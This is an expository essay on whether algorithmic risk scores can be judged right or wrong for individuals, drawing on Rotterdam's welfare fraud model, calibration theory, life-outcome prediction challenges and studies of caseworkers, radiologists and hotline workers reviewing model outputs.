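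Explanations become informative if the developer adds a guarantee, such as that the tree has only a few levels, that the output can't change by more than a certain amount per step, or that the explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of profiles, not just one. Günther and colleagues say that local explanations without such a guarantee provide no tangible information about the model, and they doubt that these methods in their current form would satisfy the EU's AI Act. This is convincing as a claim about the whole model, but it undervalues how much a single fact can help the person concerned. If Jonas learns that he would have avoided the course without the earlier year out of work, he knows which entry to check, even though he has learned almost nothing about how the model treats other people.

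### Changing one person's file in Rotterdam

Journalists have run this kind of test on a real model. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk and used the scores to choose people to investigate. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, describe a model with 315 inputs. Lighthouse Reports (2023), the newsroom behind the investigation, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article produced with WIRED, give the same number.

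The model consists of 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each, and combines their results into a score between 0 and 1. A clerk could trace any score by answering at most 4,500 questions, but would still not have an explanation for it. Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for their systems, and only Rotterdam handed over the model itself. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the source code of a file of charts.

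The journalists made two copies of these records, which covered 12,707 people, and changed only gender, listing everyone as male in one copy and female in the other. They then scored both. People were 1.25 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when listed as female as when listed as male, and their average score was almost 0.02 higher. In the unaltered records, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, because other differences between them partly offset the effect of gender.

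Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 in the real records, but by only 1.09 when the journalists changed everyone's record to show one child and left the rest as it was. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics that tend to go with having children.

The article also takes an invented person, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, and changes him step by step into "Sara", a single mother. The man is number 16,815 on the list, and people above about 27,000 were at risk of investigation.

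| Change | Places moved | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Sara differs from the man in eight of the 315 inputs. The last of the four changes, her money problems, takes her over the line. Without them she would have stayed just below it, so they are a correct counterfactual. They also moved her the fewest places. The number of places each change moves her depends on the order of the changes, and Shapley values for these four steps would average over all 24 orders. It also depends on where she is on the list, because a small increase in score moves a person past more people where many have similar scores.

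Because the trees apply different tests to men and women, being male can raise one person's score and lower another's. So although women score higher on average, being female may not raise a particular woman's score. To find out, someone has to change the sex recorded in her file and run the model again, which recipients could not do themselves.

Braun and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. Changing one entry can describe an unlikely person, such as someone over 60 with a small child, for whom the model's output may mean little. About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with around 21% in a random sample, so the scores in the experiment were higher than in normal use. The journalists also didn't have the outcomes of the investigations, so they couldn't tell whether a higher score for a group matched a higher rate of violations. Rotterdam accepted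 the overall findings on bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

Any of the three methods would fail on some of the inputs. The model recorded a caseworker's comment only as present or absent, so "shows no desire to achieve results" and "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect. A recipient could correctly learn from a counterfactual that she would have scored lower without the comment, but she would naturally assume that the caseworker had written something bad about her. About half the people in the data had the code 0 for their native language. Shapley values can quantify that code's contribution, but even the city did not know what the code meant.

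## What would show that an output is wrong for one person?

If Karin doubts her 62%, she may suspect a wrong input, a wrong calculation or a wrong probability. She can find a wrong input by comparing her file with the facts, as she did with the driving licence. A calculation is wrong if the program doesn't follow the model, for example if the office has updated the points table but the computer still uses last year's weights. A clerk can find such an error by recalculating the score or, for a network, by running a second copy of the model on the same profile.

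Suppose every entry was correct and the clerk also arrived at 62%. Karin can still say this is too high for her, but she has nothing to compare it with, because no document records her real chance of being out of work in a year. Finding work in March wouldn't show that the score was wrong, since 38 of every 100 people with a 62% risk also find work. A single outcome can only refute an output of 0% or 100%. The office also acts on the score, so if Karin finds a job after the course, the office can credit the course and she can say she never needed it.

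Large groups are easier to check. If 1,000 clients each have a 30% risk of still being out of work after a year, and their outcomes are independent, the number out of work will be between 272 and 328 about 95% of the time. A count of 400 would show that the outputs were too low for the group. A model is *calibrated* if the outcome occurs for about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% risk, and likewise for every other value.

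### Calibrated models that disagree about everyone

Suppose a model gives each of the 1,000 clients a 30% chance of being out of work a year later, and 300 of them are. That model is calibrated. A second model also uses whether each client has a driving licence. It gives 10% to the 500 clients with a licence and 50% to the 500 without one. A year later, 50 of the clients with a licence and 250 of those without one are out of work, so this model is calibrated too. Both models predict a total of 300, but their predictions differ for every client.

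A model that ignores the licence and considers earlier long-term unemployment could also be calibrated, with 20% for people who have never experienced it and 40% for people who have. The outcomes might look like this:

| | Never long unemployed | Long unemployed before |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 10 of 250 (4%) | 40 of 250 (16%) |
| No licence | 90 of 250 (36%) | 160 of 250 (64%) |

Peter has no driving licence and has never been unemployed for long. The risk is 30% among clients, 50% among non-drivers, 20% among people with a steady work history, and 36% among non-drivers with a steady work history. All four are correct frequencies. The group used to estimate a person's probability is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. Many philosophers think this is a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek argues in *The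 reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main interpretations, including probability as a degree of belief, face their own forms of the problem.

We have reason to prefer 36% for Peter, because it uses both facts and the table it comes from is more accurate on average. If we count an outcome as 1 for people out of work and 0 for the rest, the average squared error is 0.21 for the model that gives everyone 30%, 0.17 for the licence model and 0.16 for the table with both facts. But the office could also add Peter's health, languages and last employer, and each addition could change his number. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) calls it a fallacy to assume that a group's frequency bears on a person's own probability merely because the person belongs to the group.

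Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers what happens to a risk estimate as we use more facts about a person. To estimate the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months, we might look at the death rate among people of the same age and sex who smoke, drink and exercise as he does. As we matched more facts, the rate might settle at what Dawid calls Sam's "deep" risk. Dawid sees little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to collect because fewer people match as we add facts, until only Sam is left. Even in a coin toss, the deep probability of heads might be 0 or 1 if we knew enough about the coin, how it was tossed and the air.

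Dawid then starts instead with probabilities for individuals and requires them to fit the frequencies in groups. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated over all days, but not over the odd days alone. The strictest test requires calibration on every group of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Dawid shows that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass this test, their probabilities must converge over an endless sequence of days.

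This is probably as close as statistics gets to a correct probability for an individual, but it doesn't show whether any one person's probability is correct. A forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of people, including Karin, and still pass. No method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass. The right numbers also depend on the information used. Among people whom a less informed forecaster correctly puts at 30%, a better informed one may give different probabilities that average 30%, as the licence model does with 10% and 50%. Dawid writes that there are "no such things" as objective individual risks.

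If Dawid is right, an output can be wrong for Peter only relative to some stated information. The 500 non-drivers show that 30% is too low for people without a licence, so an office that knows Peter has none and still uses 30% is making an avoidable mistake. They don't show that his own risk is 50%. Dawid suggests that a law could fix which characteristics count. A person could then appeal on the grounds that relevant information was left out, but would have to make a good case.

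### Nobody with the same profile

Karin's office has records of 20,000 past clients, far too few to cover the 1.1 quadrillion profiles that its 50 properties allow. Real profiles are not spread evenly, so some will occur many times. Suppose 90% of clients give the same answer to each question, and the answers are independent. About 100 past clients would then share the most common profile. But the average client gives five unusual answers, and a client with a particular set of five has about a 1 in 570 chance of matching anyone in the records. Even one match would not be enough, because estimating a risk of 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 people with the same profile.

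The model, whether it is a points table or a network, therefore has to estimate Karin's risk from patterns in the records of people who resemble her in some respects. Matching on more properties makes the comparison group more like Karin but also smaller, until nobody is left to check the estimate against.

### Guarantees for groups

Statisticians have asked whether a method could guarantee accuracy for each profile without assuming anything about how properties and outcomes are related. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, discuss a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 mmHg. A method called split conformal prediction can ensure that such ranges are right for at least 95% of patients on average:

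1. Fit any model to half of the past records.
2. Measure its errors on the other half.
3. Find the size of error that about 95% of these cases do not exceed.
4. Add this amount to the prediction for a new patient, and subtract it, to get the range.

This works with any model, as long as the new patient comes from the same population. But the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else.

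A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with exactly their profile. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this without further assumptions. When every exact profile has probability zero, as with measurements on a continuous scale, ranges with this guarantee must have infinite expected length for almost all profiles, because the data can't rule out a sudden change in outcomes at exactly the patient's values.

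Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker guarantee of 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges so wide that they fail for only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every failure fell in the same tenth of the population, only 5% of that group would get a wrong range. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. Narrower ranges are possible if the guarantee covers only certain groups chosen in advance, such as patients who are similar by a fixed measure, but this gets harder as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

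The theorem about exact profiles does not apply directly to Karin, because her outcome is a yes or no rather than a number, and fifty yes-or-no answers allow a finite number of profiles, which can each have a probability above zero. However, *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average outcome given a profile. For a yes-or-no outcome, that average is the probability of a yes.

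Suppose two offices each have records of 20,000 past clients, and no two clients share a profile. In the first office, every client has a 30% risk of long-term unemployment. In the second, 30% of profiles, scattered without any pattern, always lead to long-term unemployment, and the rest never do. In each office, about 6,000 clients stayed unemployed, with no pattern in their profiles. Nobody could tell from the records which office they came from, or whether the next client's risk is 30%, or is either 0% or 100%.

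To get any further, we have to assume that similar people have similar risks. This is usually reasonable, but the records can't confirm it for a particular profile. The office can name groups in advance, such as villagers over 50, and check whether the outputs are calibrated in each. Karin belongs to many such groups. If the outputs are miscalibrated in one of them, she has a good argument against her score, though she may be an exception even if they are calibrated in all of them.

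### Equally accurate models, different outputs

The large Rashomon sets discussed earlier, in which many models are almost equally accurate, help an office that wants a simple model but are less welcome to someone whose result depends on which model the office picks. When such models give the same person different outputs, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each wrong about 200 of 1,000 clients could disagree about as many as 400 people or about none, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how often they disagree.

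*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, across several medical tasks, models whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable gave the same patient different predictions, though some patients were affected more than others. Higher-capacity models, which can fit more complicated patterns, conflicted less because they were more accurate. An office that gives up accuracy for a points table may therefore also make its decisions more arbitrary.

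*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a challenge to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The best model based on population registers missed 36% of the people who did. All of the top five models missed the same 21%, but at least one of the other four correctly identified each of the remaining 15%, roughly 22,000 parents in a test set of about a million people. Combining the models didn't improve the overall result.

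*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes judging how reliable an output is for one person by how much comparable models disagree about them. Suppose the office trains 100 models that are about equally accurate. If 97 of them put Karin above the 50% line, the choice of model hardly matters for her. If only 55 do, the office shouldn't treat her result as settled. The main technical difficulty is finding the full set of comparable models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whose loan one model refuses but an equally accurate one would approve, which may give the applicant grounds to question the decision.

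Disagreement between models can also help to find errors. In 2023, Roth and colleagues proposed a method for finding people about whom two models disagree substantially and using outcome data to correct the predictions for them. In the earlier example, the licence model puts Peter at 50% and the model based on work history puts him at 20%. Of the 250 people like him in both respects, 36% stayed unemployed, so both models need correcting for this group. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests such corrections and connects them to the reference class problem. The method requires enough people in the disputed group, and it can't find errors that both models share.

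### What 12,942 facts about a family could predict

Shared errors were common in the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict life outcomes for American children and their families. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept most of the rest for the final test.

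The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone. A simple baseline did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

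The teams used very different techniques, but even their most divergent predictions were closer to each other than the best predictions were to the truth. The size of an error depended mostly on the family and only weakly on the method. All the teams had trouble predicting outcomes for children with unusually high or low grades. So an office's models may all give similar predictions for Karin and still all be wrong.

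### Why the predictions failed

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction, and the main interviewer in each case didn't know how the child had done.

Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games instead. His grades recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs. Lola had a predicted average of 3.04 but reported 3.75. An elderly neighbour had looked after her before school, and her grandparents had given her an address that got her into a better school, but the survey had not measured this kind of support.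 Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 but reported 1.25. In the survey she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

Lundberg and colleagues use a standard formula to separate two sources of error:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\bigr]$$

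The first term on the right is the *irreducible error*, which arises because people with the same recorded profile $X$ have different outcomes $Y$. No model can remove it without different information. The second term is the *learning error*, the gap between the model's prediction $\hat f(X)$ and the true average for people with that profile.

The formula also shows why a wrong probability is hard to notice. Suppose the model gives 62% to everyone with a certain profile, and the true share is 52%. The irreducible error is $0.52\times0.48$, or about 0.25, and the learning error is $0.1^2$, or 0.01. A mistake of ten percentage points therefore increases the average squared error by only 4%, even though it could easily determine whether someone has to attend a course.

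Adding cases reduces only the learning error. Adding properties reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the model then has more effects to estimate from the same people. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert picked out 1,000 of the 12,942 variables and considered only pairs of them, a model would have 500,500 effects to estimate from the challenge's 2,121 training families. The interviews didn't reveal a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, since what mattered was often particular to one child.

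### Newer models of life outcomes

Six outcomes from a single study might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and the median gain over a model that used a single property was 0.01. The single-property model did better for 31% of the outcomes.

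Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as height at 15, with an $R^2$ of 0.62. But predictions using only sex and the child's height percentile at age nine were just as accurate. The results so far come from half of the families, and the study didn't include some newer methods, such as models trained in advance on many different tables.

The Dutch birth challenge did include newer methods, with far more data. It scored entries by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that were predicted, and is 1 for perfect predictions. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a model that treats a person's records as a sequence of events, and used it to predict early death. An entry that adapted life2vec scored 0.57, as did a large language model. An ordinary combination of decision trees scored 0.59,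 and only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did so.

The best model based on a survey of about 1,400 people scored 0.76, although the comparison is not quite fair because births were more common in that sample. After adjustments for this, it still scored 0.63 to 0.68. The survey asked people whether they intended to have children, and that answer alone scored 0.64 in the original sample, which suggests that one good question can be more useful for prediction than the records of millions of people.

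Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions mattered, but conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were partly random. Even a model given everything except the random part could score only 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers and 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey. The real models scored well below these ranges, so chance in reproduction explains only part of their error. The rest could come from poor data, poor methods or other kinds of chance.

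Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, report better results with a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given a history cut off at a random point, it correctly predicted both the next recorded event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the next best model. For the type of event alone, the figures were 61.6% and 58.2%, so most of the improvement was in timing. The test also assumed that some event from a fixed list would come next, whereas Karin's office needs to know whether a particular event will happen within a year. These models may well improve, but a higher average score still would not show whether the output for one person was right.

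### Can a statistic justify a judgement about one person?

Legal philosophers have long argued about similar cases. In an example from L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organiser sues a randomly chosen spectator for the price of a ticket. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, and civil courts generally require only that a claim is more likely true than not. Most people still feel the organiser should lose.

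Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the organiser lacks evidence with the right causal connection to what this spectator did. A witness who saw him climb the fence would provide such evidence, because his climbing caused the testimony. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher ask instead whether the evidence is sensitive, meaning that we would probably have believed something else if the claim had been false. They think sensitivity matters to the law mainly because of incentives. If courts convicted people on the number of unpaid seats, an individual spectator would have little reason to buy a ticket.

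Sune Holm applied the debate to algorithms in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (2023). He argues against allocating resources based solely on a prediction that provides purely statistical evidence about a person, even if doing so would increase the share of correct decisions.

The usual reply is that all evidence is statistical. Frederick Schauer defends a version of this view in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). We believe the witness at the fence because people with good eyesight are usually right about what they see in daylight. Our trust in the witness therefore also rests on a frequency, which has its own reference class problem because this witness may be less reliable at dusk or when looking at strangers.

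The reply is right that all evidence relies on generalisations, but the witness's testimony is still more sensitive than the seat count to whether this spectator paid. If he had bought a ticket, the witness would probably not have seen him on the fence, while the number of unpaid seats would have been almost the same. Rotterdam's fraud score has the same weakness as the seat count, because two welfare recipients with the same 315 inputs got the same score even if only one had broken the rules. The score might help the city decide whose papers to check, if it were fair in other respects. To conclude that someone had cheated, the city would need evidence that would probably look different if she hadn't, such as her bank statements.

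Karin's score is about the future, which nobody has witnessed. Strictly requiring individual evidence would also rule out many of her caseworker's forecasts, so it seems too strong a requirement for deciding who is offered help. If the course were voluntary, a mistaken 62% would do Karin very little harm. If the office cut her benefits because of the score, she could reasonably object that her score would have been the same if she were one of the 38 in 100 who find work.

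## Can a reviewer who knows the person improve on the output?

Karin's caseworker has met her and may know things that are not among the 50 properties. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of how such knowledge can improve on a formula's prediction. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears this should ignore the formula. The injury is too rare for a formula to include, and its effect is so obvious that nobody needs past cases to estimate it.

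Most of what reviewers know is less decisive. In a 1943 comparison, Theodore Sarbin used a formula to predict the first-quarter grades of 162 college students from their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. The formula did slightly better than university counsellors, who also had interviews and many more test results. In 1989, Meehl and two co-authors concluded that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones.

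Suppose a model's yes-or-no decisions are right for 70% of clients, and a caseworker reverses 100 of those decisions. If a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, she does more good than harm only if more than 50 of the 100 were wrong. If she picked clients at random, about 30 would be wrong. She needs to know something that helps her identify the model's mistakes, and a general feeling that a client is special isn't enough.

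### Has the model already counted it?

Suppose the model gives another client, Nadia, a 30% risk of long-term unemployment. Her caseworker knows that Nadia looks after her sick mother, which is not among the 50 properties. In the caseworker's experience, this triples the odds of long-term unemployment. A 30% risk means odds of 30 to 70. Tripling them gives 90 to 70, or a risk of 56%, which would move Nadia above the 50% line and get her a place on the course.

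This is correct only if the model's estimate does not already include the fact's effect in some other way. Nadia's last job was part-time, and she has a two-year gap in her work history. Both are common among people who care for a relative, so their weights may include some of the effect of caring. Suppose her estimate without these entries would have been 12.5%, or odds of 1 to 7, and they tripled the odds to 3 to 7 only because they point to caring. The estimate then includes the fact's full effect, and the right answer is still 30%. If the entries had instead raised the odds by a factor of only 1.5 to reach the same 30%, a factor of 2 would remain to be applied, and the right answer would be 46%.

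Bayes' rule shows which number the caseworker needs. If $x$ is Nadia's profile, $f$ is the extra fact and $Y$ means that she stays out of work, then

$$\frac{P(Y\mid x,f)}{P(\text{not }Y\mid x,f)}=\frac{P(Y\mid x)}{P(\text{not }Y\mid x)}\times\frac{P(f\mid Y,x)}{P(f\mid \text{not }Y,x)}$$

The last fraction is the rate of caring among people *with Nadia's profile* who stay out of work, divided by the rate among those with her profile who don't. The caseworker's factor of three comes from clients in general, so it is too high if the profile already contains signs of caring.

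The extra fact can even lower the risk. If Nadia's mother has since moved into a nursing home, the gap in Nadia's work history has a harmless explanation, but the model treats it like the gaps of people who looked for work for two years and found none.

With five properties, a caseworker could check whether each one has anything to do with caring. With 50 she would struggle, and with thousands of unnamed learned features she couldn't do it at all. A larger property set therefore makes review harder, both because the model has probably counted more of what she knows and because she is less able to tell how much.

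To find out, the office could have caseworkers note which clients with a score near 30% look after a relative, then count how many of those clients are out of work a year later. About 50 such clients would usually be enough to tell a rate of 30% from one of 56%. This wouldn't work for facts that rarely come up, such as a broken leg.

### Giving every output the same weight

People who have private information tend not to do this kind of calculation. In an online experiment described in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights whether or not they had valuable information of their own. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

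A caseworker who averages her estimate with the model's for every client will settle on 50% if she thinks Nadia's risk is 70% and the model's estimate is 30%. But if she knows a decisive fact that isn't in the file, such as a client's broken leg, she should use her own estimate. If she knows nothing beyond the file, she should probably use the model's estimate, assuming the model is the better forecaster.

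In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which properties the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and the error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction using only their private information, and the error fell by 34%.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* offers a reason why the second approach works. People are inconsistent, and someone who makes a full forecast must reweigh the public information, which adds random error to a step the algorithm already does consistently. If they state only how much their private information should change the forecast, they avoid most of that error. In theory, a perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well either way. Experiments with students and online workers supported the prediction that people do better with the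 second approach.

The form should therefore ask what the caseworker knows about Nadia that is not on the list, and how much difference it makes, rather than what she thinks Nadia's risk is. Then she doesn't have to combine 50 properties in her head, which people do badly. But while the list shows that caring for a relative is not one of the properties, it doesn't show how much of the effect the model already captures through the part-time job and the gap.

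### Two readings of the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 227 professional radiologists, using cases from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the chest X-ray for each case, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI did not receive. Because medical records often don't reveal the true diagnosis, the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

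The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output moved their estimates 18% closer to it, but on average did not make them more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%, but they gained nothing on average from having the AI's output as well.

The average effect includes both gains and losses. The AI's output helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but hurt their performance when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the patient was healthy.

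Agarwal and colleagues find that two mistakes together best explain the data. The radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose 20% of patients have a condition, or odds of 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by six. A patient with the shadow then has odds of 6 to 4, or a 60% chance of having the condition. The AI detects the same shadow and returns 60%. A radiologist who treats this as a second piece of evidence multiplies by six again and arrives at 36 to 4, or 90%.

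According to their theory, giving the AI too little weight would do no harm by itself, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would still move in the right direction, though not far enough. Double counting can push the estimate past the correct value, so that someone who would have decided correctly alone decides wrongly with the AI's help.

The result is discouraging because the radiologists knew what information the AI had. The researchers told them that it used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its output and tested their understanding before they began. Nadia's caseworker knows much less about what her model takes into account. Balakrishnan's participants did benefit from a list of the properties, perhaps because their private information was easier to separate from the algorithm's. A radiologist can't look at an X-ray and set aside whatever the AI has already detected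 in it.

The experiment has limits. The AI dates from 2019, and a diagnosis that agrees with specialists can still be wrong. The radiologists also knew they were diagnosing past patients, though they were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who originally read the images.

In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the trial again shows that good advice doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and we can't learn much from the trial about reviewers with private information, because the written cases contained everything the doctors knew about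 the patients.

### When an output helps the reviewer

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn double counting into a general theory. They define the value $v$ of some information as the most that a person could reduce their expected loss by using it perfectly. If $H$ is what the reviewer knows and $A$ is the model's output, then

$$\text{benefit of seeing } A=\underbrace{v(A,H)-v(H)}_{\text{what }A\text{ adds}}-\text{loss from combining them badly}$$

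The first part is never negative, because a perfect reasoner can ignore useless advice. The second part can be larger than the first, in which case the reviewer would do better without the output.

The first part can also be surprisingly large when the two sources are separate. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and doctors treat anyone whose probability of having it is above 20%. The doctor's examination multiplies a patient's odds by 30, which raises the probability to about 3%. The model's analysis of different evidence also multiplies the odds by 30. Neither result alone would lead to treatment, but together they multiply the odds by 900, which raises the probability to 47%.

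Whether an output helps a reviewer who double counts therefore depends on the *overlap*, the share of the model's information that the reviewer already has. In the theory of Amin and colleagues, an output helps even such a reviewer if the overlap is low. With medium overlap, a weak model makes the reviewer's judgment worse and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, it is always better to use either the person or the model alone.

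They also conclude that, at any level of overlap, the model alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This follows from assuming that people keep making the same mistake, so it is a reason to train reviewers rather than a forecast. The theory also treats the overlap as roughly constant while models improve, because the models draw on a fixed pool of sources. If an office started giving its caseworkers' notes to a language model, that pool would grow and the caseworkers would have less to add.

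Before designing a review, an office needs to know whether its caseworkers have any information that the model lacks. Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2023. It compares people whose recorded properties are the same, or nearly the same, so the model can't distinguish them. If the expert's judgements reflect nothing beyond those properties, swapping the judgements between two such people should make no difference to accuracy on average.

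The office could collect pairs of clients with matching profiles, where one client stayed out of work and the other didn't, and check which one the caseworker had rated as the higher risk. Guessing would be right half the time. If she was right for 65 of 100 pairs, which would happen by luck less than one time in 500, she knew something that wasn't in the profile. Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding, and found that the doctors used information missing from a standard risk score.

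An expert who passes the test shouldn't necessarily overrule the model. The doctors passed even though the risk score was arguably more accurate than their decisions. They had some information that the score lacked, but they used the shared information less well. In later work, Alur and colleagues looked for groups of patients whom a model can't tell apart but experts can. On one set of chest X-rays, human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, although the algorithm was better on average.

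### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016, the county introduced a model that condenses hundreds of administrative records into a score from 1 to 20. If the model's score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

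A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. This appears to have been sensible, since more than half of the underestimated cases that workers investigated led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other cases in the same range.

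Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of reports that the system scored 18 or higher, and still investigated 57% of those it had scored that high by mistake. At lower scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could still hear the call and look at the original records, and that they had learned to judge cases before the score existed. Both helped them assess the family independently of the score. The fault also reduced the overlap between the workers' information and the model's, because the workers had correct information where the model had zeros. They may have reached a different conclusion from better data without ever noticing that anything was wrong with a score.

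This makes the study good evidence that people can catch the effects of wrong inputs. It is much weaker evidence about Nadia's problem, where every input is right and the question is whether one more fact should change the result. The researchers judged the workers mainly against the recalculated score, so they could hardly detect cases where that score was wrong for the family. We also don't know whether workers who joined later, and have never decided without a score, would do as well.

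### Do explanations help?

Explanations may not help a reviewer decide when to trust an output. In a summary of earlier research, Amin and colleagues write that explanations don't appear to reduce people's over-reliance on AI, and that in some studies they increased it. Similarly, people in the flat-price experiments who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting an obvious mistake.

Hotline workers saw neither an explanation nor any of the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues speculate that with this information, workers might have noticed a zero where they expected a criminal record and reported the fault. But they might also have trusted the neat summary, stopped opening the original records, and missed more of the underestimated cases.

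The type of explanation probably matters. Explaining why Nadia's score is 30% gives her caseworker reasons to accept it, but doesn't help the caseworker add what she knows. A list of what the model did *not* receive shows the caseworker where to look for something new, and the demand experiment suggests that even a plain list of inputs can improve predictions. The radiologists' results show that such information is not always enough. An office should therefore test an explanation by whether it makes the final decisions more accurate, rather than by whether caseworkers like it.

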